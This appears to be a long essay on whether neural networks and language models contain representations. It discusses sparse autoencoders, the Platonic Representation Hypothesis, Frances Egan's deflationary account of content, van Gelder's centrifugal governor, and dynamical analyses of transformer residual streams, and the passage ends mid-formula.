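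So the trained models contain something that the random ones lack, but the interpretability score doesn't measure it. The score measures how easy it is to describe when a unit is active, which depends on what information the unit carries. A random network represents words in the loosest engineering sense, but it can't use that information. Its answer can't be changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", because it doesn't give either answer. The result is a good reason to run every such test on a random network as well, and to distrust any claim about representation that rests only on readable descriptions.

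An autoencoder may recover features badly because the autoencoder is flawed or because there are no such features to recover. To separate these possibilities, in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose units they knew in advance. They trained it on children's stories and designed it so that, in part of each layer, only 8 of 8,192 neurons could be active at once. The output of that part is always a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find.

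They gave a TopK autoencoder the right number of units and the right sparsity, but the cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest one in the dictionary averaged only 0.465. Song's group did much better with artificial data, so matching the size and sparsity isn't enough when the data come from language. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, scored 0.709. That fits Dhor and Chen's complaint about the standard objective, since a transcoder takes account of the computation that produced the activations.

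The neurons in this model also seem to affect its predictions. Given a sentence about Jack, who was hungry and "went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons were almost enough to reproduce that prediction. When the researchers pushed a neuron associated with hunger far in the opposite direction, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. These results are better evidence than the neurons' high interpretability scores, given what Heap's group found about such scores.

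In this model, then, the autoencoder was at fault. But Korznikov and colleagues designed the model to have sparse units, and an ordinary language model may not have a comparable set. When they compressed one of the model's sparse layers into an ordinary dense one, each new neuron mixed about 150 of the old ones.

### The same skull twice

Even perfect tools might reveal something less tidy than the word "representation" suggests. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, without a fixed goal, and one of the networks that evolved there draws a skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train another network to draw exactly the same skull.

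These networks are unusually easy to examine. Each takes a pixel's position as input and returns that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can also turn a neuron's values across all the pixels into an image, and see how the skull builds up from one neuron to the next. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

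The two networks produced the same picture in very different ways. The evolved one was fairly orderly. In a network of this kind, a single neuron that responds equally to the left and right sides of the picture can make everything built on it symmetrical. The trained one was fractured, meaning that it handled one regularity with several disconnected pieces, and entangled, meaning that things that should have been independent affected each other. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a picture in which changing someone's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. They found it much easier to vary meaningful aspects of the picture by adjusting weights in the evolved networks.

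They suggest that large models may have the same problem. A model might learn arithmetic once for calculus and again for physics, so improving one would not improve the other. They compare this to code copied and pasted into many files, where fixing one copy leaves the others broken.

The skulls show that two networks can give identical outputs without having similar insides. They are weaker evidence about language models, as Kumar's group acknowledge, because drawing one small picture is a toy problem. A network that only has to reproduce a fixed set of pixels gains nothing by reusing its parts, but a language model must handle far more sentences than it could store, which should favour at least some reuse. Language models probably contain some reuse and some duplication. The vector that turns countries into their capitals is an example of reuse, although it often failed, while the local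 rules in Othello-GPT look rather like copied code.

The hypothesis still assumes that networks represent things, because to say that a model has split its knowledge of addition into pieces, a researcher has to identify each piece as being about addition. But it challenges the expectation that a model has a single representation of each thing, which the rest of the model uses. A model with fractured representations might store the location of Anna's keys in several places. Correcting one of them would then fix the answer to "Where are the keys?" but not the answer to "What would she lose if someone stole the desk?" Attributing representations to such a model would still explain individual mistakes, but it would be a poor way to predict which mistakes occur together.

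### Plato, Aristotle and chance

If researchers merely imposed representations on networks, it would be surprising for independently trained networks to organise things in the same way. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models are increasingly doing so. If that is right, it is evidence that the representations are not merely imposed.

One of their tests compares a vision model with a language model, using pictures and their captions. For each picture, the researchers find the ten other pictures that the vision model treats as most similar. For its caption, they find the ten other captions that the language model treats as most similar, and count how many of these belong to the ten pictures. This measure is local because it uses only near neighbours. Centered kernel alignment, a global measure, compares the whole pattern of similarities.

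Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways bigger models can look more alike by chance. With a fixed number of test items, global similarity measures give higher scores to models with longer activation vectors, even when the vectors are unrelated. Bigger models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

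To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold τ that scores rarely exceed by chance. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (s_max − τ)

where s is the original score and s_max is the highest possible one. Any score below the threshold counts as zero.

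Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between the global measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85, which is less surprising given that shuffled captions would share only about 1% of their neighbours, whatever the model's size. With more capable language models, the pairs matched better on which items were close together, but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one rather than a refutation.

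The correction may have removed some of the global trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that chance similarity on the global measure varies from layer to layer. When researchers correct the best match among all layers, the threshold tends to reflect the layers with the highest chance similarity, even if the real match is elsewhere. In one family of language models, this turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they instead compared middle or final layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

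The local agreement is also open to some doubt. In another 2026 study, Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap falls sharply in much larger collections of pictures, unless researchers also count more neighbours. Shi and colleagues reply that this is at least partly because the test has become stricter. In a larger collection, the same number of neighbours covers a smaller region, so overlap requires agreement on finer distinctions.

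If the models do agree, that would be a real discovery about them, since the agreement depends on matching each picture with its own caption and disappears when researchers shuffle the captions. But, as Landau and Keren argue, it wouldn't solve the disjunction problem. Two models that both react to bees as they do to flies match perfectly, whether their states mean "fly" or "fly or bee". A match with a vision model also doesn't show that a language model represents the things in the pictures, since a model that tracked only the statistics of words might match too.

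Landau and Keren also treat the chance similarities that Gröger's group found as a practical example of this problem about content. That seems to conflate two problems. Correcting for chance helps establish whether two models are really alike, but even if they were exactly alike, we would still need a reason to say what their states were about.

The criticism is strongest against an ambitious reading of the Platonic hypothesis. Huh's group connected it with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren also consider a more modest reading, in which models trained on large amounts of data come to share a statistical model of whatever produced the data. Matching activations can support the modest claim, but they don't settle what any particular state represents.

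For the ambitious claim, Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the states that carry the content, show how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks, and find which later parts of the network use them. The shared neighbourhoods would be a natural place to start. If "wolf" is close to "dog" in several models, researchers could move "wolf" towards "herring" in each one and test whether the models start to output that wolves have gills.

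## Is content in the network or only in our account of it?

People can know the same facts about a model and still disagree about whether its inner state is mistaken, as in the Kraków example. The philosopher Frances Egan offers an explanation in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She argues that such states are real but that their content is part of our description of them.

Realists about content look for a relation, such as having a certain evolutionary function, that ties a state to what it is about. Egan denies that there is any such relation. She also denies that content is essential to a state, since a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none. On her view, people always ascribe content for some purpose, such as explaining how an animal catches its food. She writes mainly about brains but means the view to cover computational theories of cognition in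 general, including those that use neural networks.

### An adding machine and a frog

Egan's simplest example, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), is a machine that adds. Two of its physical states, p₁ and p₂, together cause a third, p₃. To explain why this counts as adding, we need two mappings. The realization function, f_R, picks out the features of the physical states that matter to the process and ignores the rest. This gives us the vehicles, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The interpretation function, f_I, then pairs each vehicle with a number. The machine adds if the causes and the numbers line up:

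f_I(s₃) = f_I(s₁) + f_I(s₂)

If s₁ goes with 4 and s₂ with 3, for example, they must cause the state that goes with 7.

Egan calls these numbers mathematical content. They give us a compact description of the machine's causal organisation, and she sees little point in asking whether the machine *really* represents them. She treats more complicated calculations the same way. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of the visual system computes how quickly light intensity changes from point to point across an image, which helps to locate edges. The mathematics is not about edges, and another system could apply the same calculation to sound.

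An explanation of vision therefore needs more than the function the system computes. Egan adds the algorithm, the structures it works on, and some facts about the normal environment, such as which external conditions reliably go with which internal states. She calls all this the theory proper and holds that it is enough to explain why the system usually succeeds and sometimes fails. If a scientist then says that one of the structures *represents* an edge, Egan calls this a "gloss", an informal description of what the theory has already explained.

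A gloss still has to fit the facts. Egan points out that nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as share prices unless those states followed the stock market. But the facts often allow several glosses. The state that makes a frog snap normally occurs when there is a fly, which is also food and a small, dark, moving thing. Egan thinks the choice depends on what the scientist wants to explain. "Fly" suits a study of the frog's place in its environment, "food" a study of how the frog survives, and "small, dark, moving thing" a study of how its eyes and brain work. The chosen gloss then determines what counts as an error. If the frog snaps at a small dark pellet flying past, the state is wrong under the gloss "fly" but correct under "small, dark, moving thing".

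### Realists and fictionalists

In *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so representations are as real as neurons. Egan accepts this for the vehicles, the physical states that carry content. She compares them to genes, which biologists group by their power to produce proteins, ignoring some of their chemistry. But she thinks scientists can't simply observe a vehicle's content, because their own purposes help determine it.

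Fictionalists regard talk of representations as a useful fiction. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, compares this to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. Fictionalism is attractive because nobody has to explain how a fictional thing gets its content. But Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, argues that fictionalism doesn't escape that problem, and that fictional representations can't do the explaining that cognitive science needs. Egan rejects fictionalism for a similar reason, which is that a fictional object couldn't trigger a frog's tongue as something inside the frog does.

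Another objection is that fictionalism about the mind undermines itself, because pretending is a mental state. Toon argues in *Fictionalism and intentionality* that a fictionalist can avoid this "cognitive collapse". The objection is in any case weaker against fictionalism about language models, since people would be doing the pretending.

### The squares of an Othello board

Egan's division fits Othello-GPT well. The function it computes takes the moves so far and returns a probability for each possible next move, with nearly all the probability on legal ones. Its algorithm seems to consist largely of local rules that adjust the activations along directions that differ from square to square. Later layers use the results to make particular moves more or less likely. The relevant fact about the environment is that the games in the training data followed the rules of Othello. In such games,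 the activation for a square nearly always matches the owner of the disc there. When researchers reverse that activation, the network's predicted moves change to those that would be legal if the disc belonged to the other player.

This account mentions discs and squares without saying that any state is about them. If we add the gloss that a certain state represents the disc on one square as the opponent's, we can sort the network's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. When the network makes an illegal move and the state doesn't match the disc, misrepresentation may be the cause. If all such states match their discs, the fault must lie in how later layers use them. The gloss also connects the mechanism to the ability we wanted to explain, which was the network's ability to follow the rules of a board game when it receives only lists of moves.

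We could sort the runs without the gloss by listing those in which the activation doesn't match the disc. The gloss adds that the activation is *mistaken* in these cases, and whether we should say that may depend on what we are studying. Suppose researchers reverse a state on purpose. Someone studying how the network plays the actual game will say that the state now misrepresents the board, while someone studying how it would play in a different position may say that the state correctly represents that position. Both will predict the same moves, as we would expect if Egan is right.

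### Can researchers find the vehicles first?

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't identify vehicles without assigning content to them. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something of interest, such as a cue or a movement, and provisionally take the signal to represent it. They then revise their ideas about the signal and its content together. They may decide that the timing of a cell's firing matters rather than its rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies argue that if content plays such a large part in finding the vehicles, it is artificial to place it outside the theory.

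Research on Othello-GPT seems to support them, since researchers could read the board accurately with linear probes only when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A better guess about the content apparently led the researchers to the activations that carry it.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the researchers' guess concerns an experimental variable, which helps determine content but isn't content itself. Who owns a disc is a fact about the game, and researchers can discover that an activation depends on it before deciding what the activation is about. Any content they ascribe early on serves as a placeholder that guides the search. Egan adds that scientists want their theories to hold even in environments where the gloss that helped build them would not apply.

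That is a good answer about content, but Mace and Roskies also suspect that the vehicles themselves depend partly on scientists' choices. Language models give this suspicion some support, since one dictionary of features may have a single direction for Albert Einstein where another has several. The effect of changing an activation along any of these directions is a fact about the model, but it is less clear whether the model contains a definite number of vehicles for Einstein. Egan could reply that biologists also disagree about what counts as a single gene, yet few people conclude that genes are unreal.

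Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* raises a related problem about which function a system computes. Some electronic gates have a low output voltage only when both inputs are low. If high voltage stands for "true", such a gate is an OR gate, because its output is true when at least one input is. If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate is an AND gate, because its output is true only when both inputs are. The gate can be connected to two pressure sensors and a mechanical arm so that the arm moves when something presses either sensor, or so that it moves only when something presses both. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent can explain why the gate computes OR in one case and AND in the other. If that is right, and content is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

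Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the arm behaves differently because the gate receives different voltages, which is a fact about causes and not about what represents what. That seems right, because someone who knew how the sensors affected the gate and how the gate affected the arm could predict every movement without knowing what any voltage stood for. But they couldn't work out from the gate alone which function it computes.

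Egan's emphasis on vehicles also makes her surprisingly strict about when a theory is committed to representations. In 2018 she discusses Michael Rescorla's argument from Bayesian theories of perception, which describe perceptual states by what they represent in the world. Egan answers that these theories usually don't specify any inner structures or causal processes, so they aren't yet committed to representations. By the same standard, a chatbot's sensible conversation would not be enough to show that it contains representations.

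### What work is left for content?

Egan compares ascribing content to measuring temperature. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we place its temperature on a numerical scale without supposing that the room contains the number 20. Orlandi asks why ascriptions of content should predict a system's behaviour so well if the system has no content of its own. Realists answer that they predict it well because the system's states have that content.

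Egan thinks content only seems to explain a state's causal role because people choose contents that summarise that role. Describing the content of the frog's state as "fly" draws attention to what normally causes the state, while "food" draws attention to what it normally leads to. William Bechtel argues that neuroscientists studied the rat's place cells to discover what they represent. Egan replies that the real achievement was finding out which locations make the cells fire and how their firing guides the rat. Once scientists know that, she thinks, saying that the cells represent locations is a convenience.

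A realist might reply that these facts are just what it *is* for a cell to represent a location. Much then depends on whether such facts single out one content, though Orlandi doesn't think they have to. Even if we can't say exactly what a toad's state represents, it may still represent something, and our interests needn't decide what. The way the mechanism works and the environment it works in rule out many answers. Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Similarly, if the ear and the eye performed the same calculation, their states might still be of different kinds because their function was to represent different things.

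Orlandi is right that our interests could affect which truth we mention without making it any less true. We might describe a heart by its weight or by its pumping, and both descriptions are true. But the frog's possible contents are harder to combine, because the frog's state is correct about the pellet under some of them and mistaken under others. A realist who accepts them all has to say that the state is both. That isn't a contradiction if the state has several contents, but the realist gives up the single, definite standard of error that many realists hoped to find.

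Another disagreement concerns a person on Earth and their exact physical duplicate on an imagined Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemistry. The person thinks about water, and the duplicate thinks about the other liquid. Egan says that both have the same inner state, and that the two contents pick it out much as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers refer to the same property, whereas the two liquids are different substances. The objection seems to miss the point of the comparison, in which the contents correspond to the numbers and the inner state to the temperature.

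Anyone who has a language model's weights can copy them, so duplicates are common. If people use one copy for geography and another for linguistics, Egan would say that the copies have the same states and that people have reason to describe them differently. For a realist like Orlandi, who distinguishes states partly by what they are there to represent, the copies might have different states even though every number in them is the same.

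### Success and failure before the gloss

Egan intends the theory proper to be free of content, but a reader commenting on her precis of the book argued that it is less neutral than it looks because it explains successes. We could describe a frog in purely chemical terms, and when we call part of it a mechanism for catching prey, we are already interpreting it. Egan accepts that scientists start with an ability described in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is, but she denies that their explanation must use the same terms. Similarly, an engineer can explain why a bridge is safe in terms of loads and steel alone.

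The idea of success is harder to keep out of the claim that a system computes a certain function. Egan acknowledges that real calculators compute addition only "under idealization". Suppose an adding machine gives 6 for 4 + 3 but is otherwise correct. We could say that it computes addition with one fault, or that it faultlessly computes a function that differs from addition only at that point. Everything the machine does fits both descriptions. To prefer addition, we need some idea of what the machine ought to do, so the theory proper already contains a standard of error.

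Egan could reply that this standard comes from the ability we are trying to explain and applies to the machine's answers, not its inner states. A machine can give the wrong sum even if nothing inside it is about the wrong number. This is a reasonable defence, and it fits Othello-GPT, whose moves are legal or illegal regardless of what we say about its activations. But it makes the theory proper less neutral than a description of the machine's physics.

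Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, accepts much of Egan's account of science but resists extending it to everyday life. Chirimuuta argues that scientists describe the mind in terms of causes because scientific explanation requires it, not because they have discovered that causes are all there is, so their theories give us no reason to doubt that people really do think about things. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that we don't have to choose between the scientific picture and the everyday one. Still, the exchange gives us reason to be careful about moving from a deflationary view of a network's parts to a deflationary view of everything we say about minds.

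### What do neuroscientists mean by the word?

Egan's view would be easier to assess if scientists used "representation" consistently. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya, 2017) notes that researchers have no widely accepted view of what makes neural activity a representation, though this hasn't held up research. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) tested how researchers apply the word. It surveyed 736 people and analysed the answers of 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read about experiments in which, for example, part of the brain responded to pictures of faces, then rated six descriptions of this activity, including that it "represented", "responded to" or "carried information about" the faces.

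In Favela and Machery's survey, the great majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular case of brain activity was a representation, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". They were much more willing to say that the brain responded to faces or processed them. It made little difference whether the activity occurred in one neuron or a whole brain area. Favela and Machery also did not find that people were more willing to say "represents" when the activity had a function in a larger network. Another experiment described a brain area that normally responds to faces but responded once to a house, and neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the brain had misrepresented anything.

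Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it. They suggest that scientists might reform the concept or drop it. That may be too harsh, because the stories in their survey gave little evidence about what would happen if someone altered the activity, so a careful researcher might well choose the middle of the scale.

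In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) objects that a concept can be useful without sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and it would be pointless to ask them whether traffic is a fluid. Richmond thinks we should instead test what scientists can do once they describe something as a representation, such as what they can predict.

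Egan, Favela, Machery and others argued about the results in a podcast, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (2025), hosted by Paul Middlebrooks. Egan thinks neuroscientists mostly have causes and correlations in mind, and that they say "represents" because they are explaining abilities that we judge by how well people exercise them. Scientists who study digestion aren't explaining abilities of that kind. The neuroscientist John Krakauer gave an example that fits her view. Researchers seldom say the nerves behind a simple stretch reflex represent anything, but they readily say it of the prefrontal cortex, even when they have found the same kind of correlation. Machery replied that "represents" can't just mean "responds to", because survey participants treated the two expressions so differently.

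They also disagreed about how much harm the loose usage does. The philosopher Rosa Cao was content to let each field keep its own sense of the word, including the sense in which any activation in a deep network is a representation, as long as nobody switches from one sense to another. Favela would rather drop the word, and worried that similar words, such as "hallucinating", mislead the public about AI. Egan complained of "egregious misuse", especially by philosophers who think neuroscience has already explained how brain states can be about things.

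Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe a paper by Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa, who argue that an unsettled concept of representation leaves neuroscientists more options while they develop their theories. In another paper from the same collection, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs fundamentally from cognitive scientists' in how it treats content, error and use. If they are right, a gloss that works well in neuroscience may mislead people who apply it to a language model.

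### When a gloss misleads

If Egan is right, once we know what a state correlates with and what it does, there is no further fact about whether it represents something. We can ask whether the claim that it does fits those findings and helps with the task at hand, but not whether the claim is true independently of any purpose. A critic who says that networks contain no representations can then dispute little, provided that the networks contain suitable vehicles and someone has a good use for the gloss. Critics who call content idle are partly right, since on Egan's view it causes nothing, but she thinks we need it to connect the mechanism with the ability.

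On this view, the most important complaint is that the vocabulary misleads people, and experiments can still support it. "World model" is a poor gloss on Othello-GPT if it leads readers to expect a general grasp of the rules, because researchers have tested that expectation and found evidence against it. Experiments can't settle the Kraków case in the same way. A developer who wants correct answers about geography has good reason to say that the state behind "Warsaw" misrepresents Poland, and a linguist studying how people write has good reason not to. Most realists would say at least one of them is wrong about the model, while Egan can say they know the same facts about it and need different descriptions.

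## Can a dynamical description do without representations?

Egan keeps a system's inner states and treats their content as a description that suits our purposes. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would drop talk of representation altogether and explain a system by how its state changes, using the mathematics that physicists apply to pendulums and springs. The best-known argument for this is in Timothy van Gelder's 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, whose main example is part of a steam engine.

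### A device that keeps an engine steady

A steam engine speeds up when its workload falls or its boiler pressure rises, which is a problem if it drives spinning machinery. In the late eighteenth century, James Watt solved this with the centrifugal governor. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards. They are connected to the throttle valve, so as they rise they reduce the flow of steam and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and let in more steam.

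Van Gelder contrasts this with an imaginary governor that works like a computer program. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to turn the valve, turn it and start again. Such a device would need symbols for speed and pressure, and parts that passed the symbols to one another. Watt's governor has no separate steps of measuring and calculating. Its arms simply move according to this equation:

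θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so the spindle turns at nω. The strength of gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and the friction at the hinges is r. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, without which the arms would keep swinging past their resting place.

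When the arms are at rest, θ′ and θ″ are both zero, so the first two terms must balance. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, this gives

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

If the arms are 0.3 metres long, they rest at about 48° when the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, and at about 59° when it turns at 8. Below about 5.7 radians per second the equation has no solution, and the arms hang straight down.

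Suppose someone disconnects a few machines and the spindle's speed jumps from 7 to 8. For an instant the arms are still at 48°, but the outward effect is now stronger than gravity, so they accelerate upwards at about 7.5 radians per second squared. As the arms rise, they close the valve. This slows the engine, which lowers the angle at which the arms would come to rest. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms therefore keep changing each other. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, calls this relationship dynamical coupling. Two systems are coupled if the state of each determines, at every moment, how the other will change.

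### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Each resting angle goes with one speed, which suggests that the angle represents the speed. Van Gelder gives several reasons to reject this, and Bechtel answers each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

Van Gelder first observes that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that an explanation doesn't need the word if it describes something that functions as a representation. The flywheel's speed can't turn a valve directly, so Watt added arms to convert the speed into a form the valve could use. The valve responds to the angle of the arms, which stands in for the speed, and on Bechtel's view we don't understand the governor until we recognize this.

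Van Gelder also denies that the angle and the speed are properly correlated, because they match only when the engine is running steadily. Just after the jump in the example, the arms are at the angle for a speed of 7 while the spindle turns at 8. Wheeler, who sympathises with van Gelder, adds that the periods when the angle and speed don't match matter most, because that is when the governor has something to correct. Bechtel answers that representations often lag behind what they represent. The angle is briefly out of date, so it partly misrepresents the speed, as any representation can.

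Van Gelder considers his deepest argument to be that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. He thinks this relationship is too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another, an idea he calls "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply". Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand for something it also changes, and that seems right. A dieter may eat less because of the number on the bathroom scales, and so change their weight, but the number still represents their weight.

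So neither lag nor feedback prevents the angle from being a representation, but that doesn't show that it is one. Bechtel argues that it is, because Watt put the arms there so that the valve could respond to the speed. But a gun's firing pin is there for a similar reason, and it fails Ramsey's job description challenge. We can say that the arms misrepresent the speed just after it jumps, but that doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the equation. Van Gelder's conclusion about the governor is therefore more plausible than his arguments for it.

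### From an engine to a mind

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, agrees that the governor has no representations but asks what this has to do with minds. Van Gelder suggests that cognitive systems may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the abstract computer that mathematicians use to define computation. Eliasmith points out that the governor, unlike the Turing machine, doesn't define a precise class of systems. Unlike an artificial neuron, it also isn't a basic unit for building a model of the brain. The governor is therefore only an analogy, which can't establish that minds lack representations because governors do. However, van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, presents the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis.

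Van Gelder also leaves room for representations. He and Robert Port allow that a dynamical system might represent things by its trajectories (the paths its state takes) or by its attractors (states it moves towards from many starting points, such as the governor's resting angle). Eliasmith objects that if so many things can be representations, it is hard to see why the governor's arms can't be. Bechtel accepts the concession and treats attractors and trajectories as new *formats* for representations, alongside the pictures and sentences that cognitive scientists already argue about. The eye-movement network that Shagrir discusses, with its line of stable states, seems to be an example. A dynamical description of that network is accurate and compatible with a representational one.

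The equation for the governor gives a partly static description. To find the arms' resting angle, we treat the engine's speed as fixed, even though the governor's purpose is to change it. We then let the speed vary and work out how the arms move toward a resting angle that keeps changing.

Researchers have learned more by applying the same technique to systems that do something closer to thinking. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer used simulated evolution to produce agents with a few neurons. Each agent had to open its mouth for edible food and keep it shut for inedible food. One of two smells indicated which kind was coming, but the researchers occasionally swapped the smells' meanings. To analyse a successful agent with three neurons, they first held the smell constant and found where the network's state would settle. Then they let the smells and rewards come and go, and traced how the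 state changed. The network's states clustered in a few regions, and the researchers could summarise its behaviour as a machine that steps between a few discrete states, switching cycles whenever the smells changed meaning.

The discrete states are not arbitrary, even though nobody designed them, because the network moves from one region to another. The region it occupies depends on which smell currently signals food, and determines how the agent responds to the next smell. That makes the region a better candidate for a representation than the governor's arms, and the researchers found it by analyzing the network's dynamics.

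### Desert ants and a missing sideboard

Enactivists hold that we should understand minds through the activity of living things in their surroundings. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a radical version, which holds that most of what people and animals do involves no inner content. They argue that nobody has explained in scientific terms how an inner state could be true or refer to something. Walmsley (2017) replies in *Please Explain* that they must then supply another explanation of intelligent behaviour, and that neither of the two they offer is a full replacement.

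If you wag your index fingers from side to side in parallel and gradually speed up, they will abruptly switch to moving in and out together. In 1985 Haken, Kelso and Bunz published a dynamical model whose equations predict this switch. Walmsley argues that the equations describe the switch without explaining it. Similarly, we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. This objection works against equations that researchers have merely fitted to behaviour. But some dynamical models do explain, such as the equation for the centrifugal governor, where each term corresponds to a force on the arms.

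The other explanation appeals to history. Jan Degenaar and Myin describe someone who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years and keeps taking the same curve after the sideboard is gone. Her past explains why she does this but, as Walmsley notes, it leaves open what in her produces the curve now, and that might be a representation.

Walmsley's hardest case for the enactivists is an experiment with desert ants. Wehner and Srinivasan let ants walk 20 metres from their nest to a feeder, then moved them several hundred metres to a similar feeder in a test area. The ants walked straight to where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them, and began searching there. Habit couldn't have taken them to a spot they had never visited, and following landmarks would have led them to the real nest. Something in the ants must have kept track of the distance and direction home.

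Someone could write a dynamical equation for that inner state too. But to predict where the ant stops, the equation would need a quantity that matched the distance to the nest and kept its value after the researchers moved the ant. Such a quantity would guide the ant in the nest's absence, and in this experiment its value was wrong. It would be much more like the groove in Ramsey's toy car than like the governor's arms. Walmsley defends only the kind of representation found in classical computers, but the ant is a problem for anyone who hopes replacing the vocabulary will remove the need for stand-ins.

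### A transformer as a moving point

Several groups have recently applied the dynamical approach to language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector for each token has 4,096 entries, so we can think of it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Each layer then moves the point:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ))

This is the residual stream's usual update, with ℓ numbering the layers. It has the same form as Euler's method, which approximates a smooth curve by many short straight steps. The layers correspond to moments in time. Attention lets the points influence one another. In 2023, Geshkovski and colleagues modelled tokens as interacting particles that gather into clusters as they pass through the layers.

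That work was mostly theoretical. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured the paths in Llama. They ran the model on 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and recorded the last token's vector twice in each of the 32 layers, which gave 64 positions along each path. The steps between positions grew longer towards the end of the path. When they plotted the value of each of the vector's 4,096 entries against its rate of change, the curve tended to loop, making 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. The loops are less remarkable than they sound, because almost anything that repeatedly rises and falls will trace them in a plot of that kind.

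In a second experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts pushed the point off its path to see whether it would return. They used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They reduced the space to the two dimensions along which the paths varied most and "teleported" the activations to positions on a grid in that plane. The path tended to return towards its original course after a jump at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often finished far from it after a jump at the very beginning or near the end. They suggest that the model may correct its own errors, much as the governor's arms return to their resting angle.

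A single prompt is limited evidence, and the researchers tracked the paths without reporting whether the model went on to produce the same words. They also acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found that in models working through reasoning problems, the paths swung back and forth instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors. The coherence score was about −0.4 whatever the subject or the size of the model. The paper suggests that the swinging comes from the way transformers alternate between attention and the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. If so, the swinging reflects how transformers are built and tells us little about what any of them is computing.

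"Attractor" is also a loose term here. The governor follows the same equation throughout, so its arms have time to settle. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the path stops after the last layer.

### Seven directions out of 4,096

It is more informative to track a small change in an activation as it passes through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) did this in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, again with 1,000 passages. For each layer, they calculated a matrix J(ℓ) that describes how a small change in h(ℓ) alters h(ℓ+1). Multiplying the matrices for all the layers gives the effect of a small change in the input to the first layer on the output of the last.

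To count how many directions survive the journey, they used a measure called effective rank:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

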